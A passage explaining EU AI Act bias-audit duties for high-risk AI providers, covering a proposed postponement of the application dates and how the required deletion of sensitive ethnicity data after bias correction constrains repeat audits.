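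These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and admissions. It also proposed letting more organisations use sensitive data to correct bias. A provider should check the current text of the Act before planning an audit around either date.

The exception also limits repeat audits, because the provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If it deletes the ethnicity labels right after applying a correction, it can't use them to check whether the correction worked. The original plan should therefore include a fresh audit of the corrected system. A later audit of a new model version may need newly collected labels.
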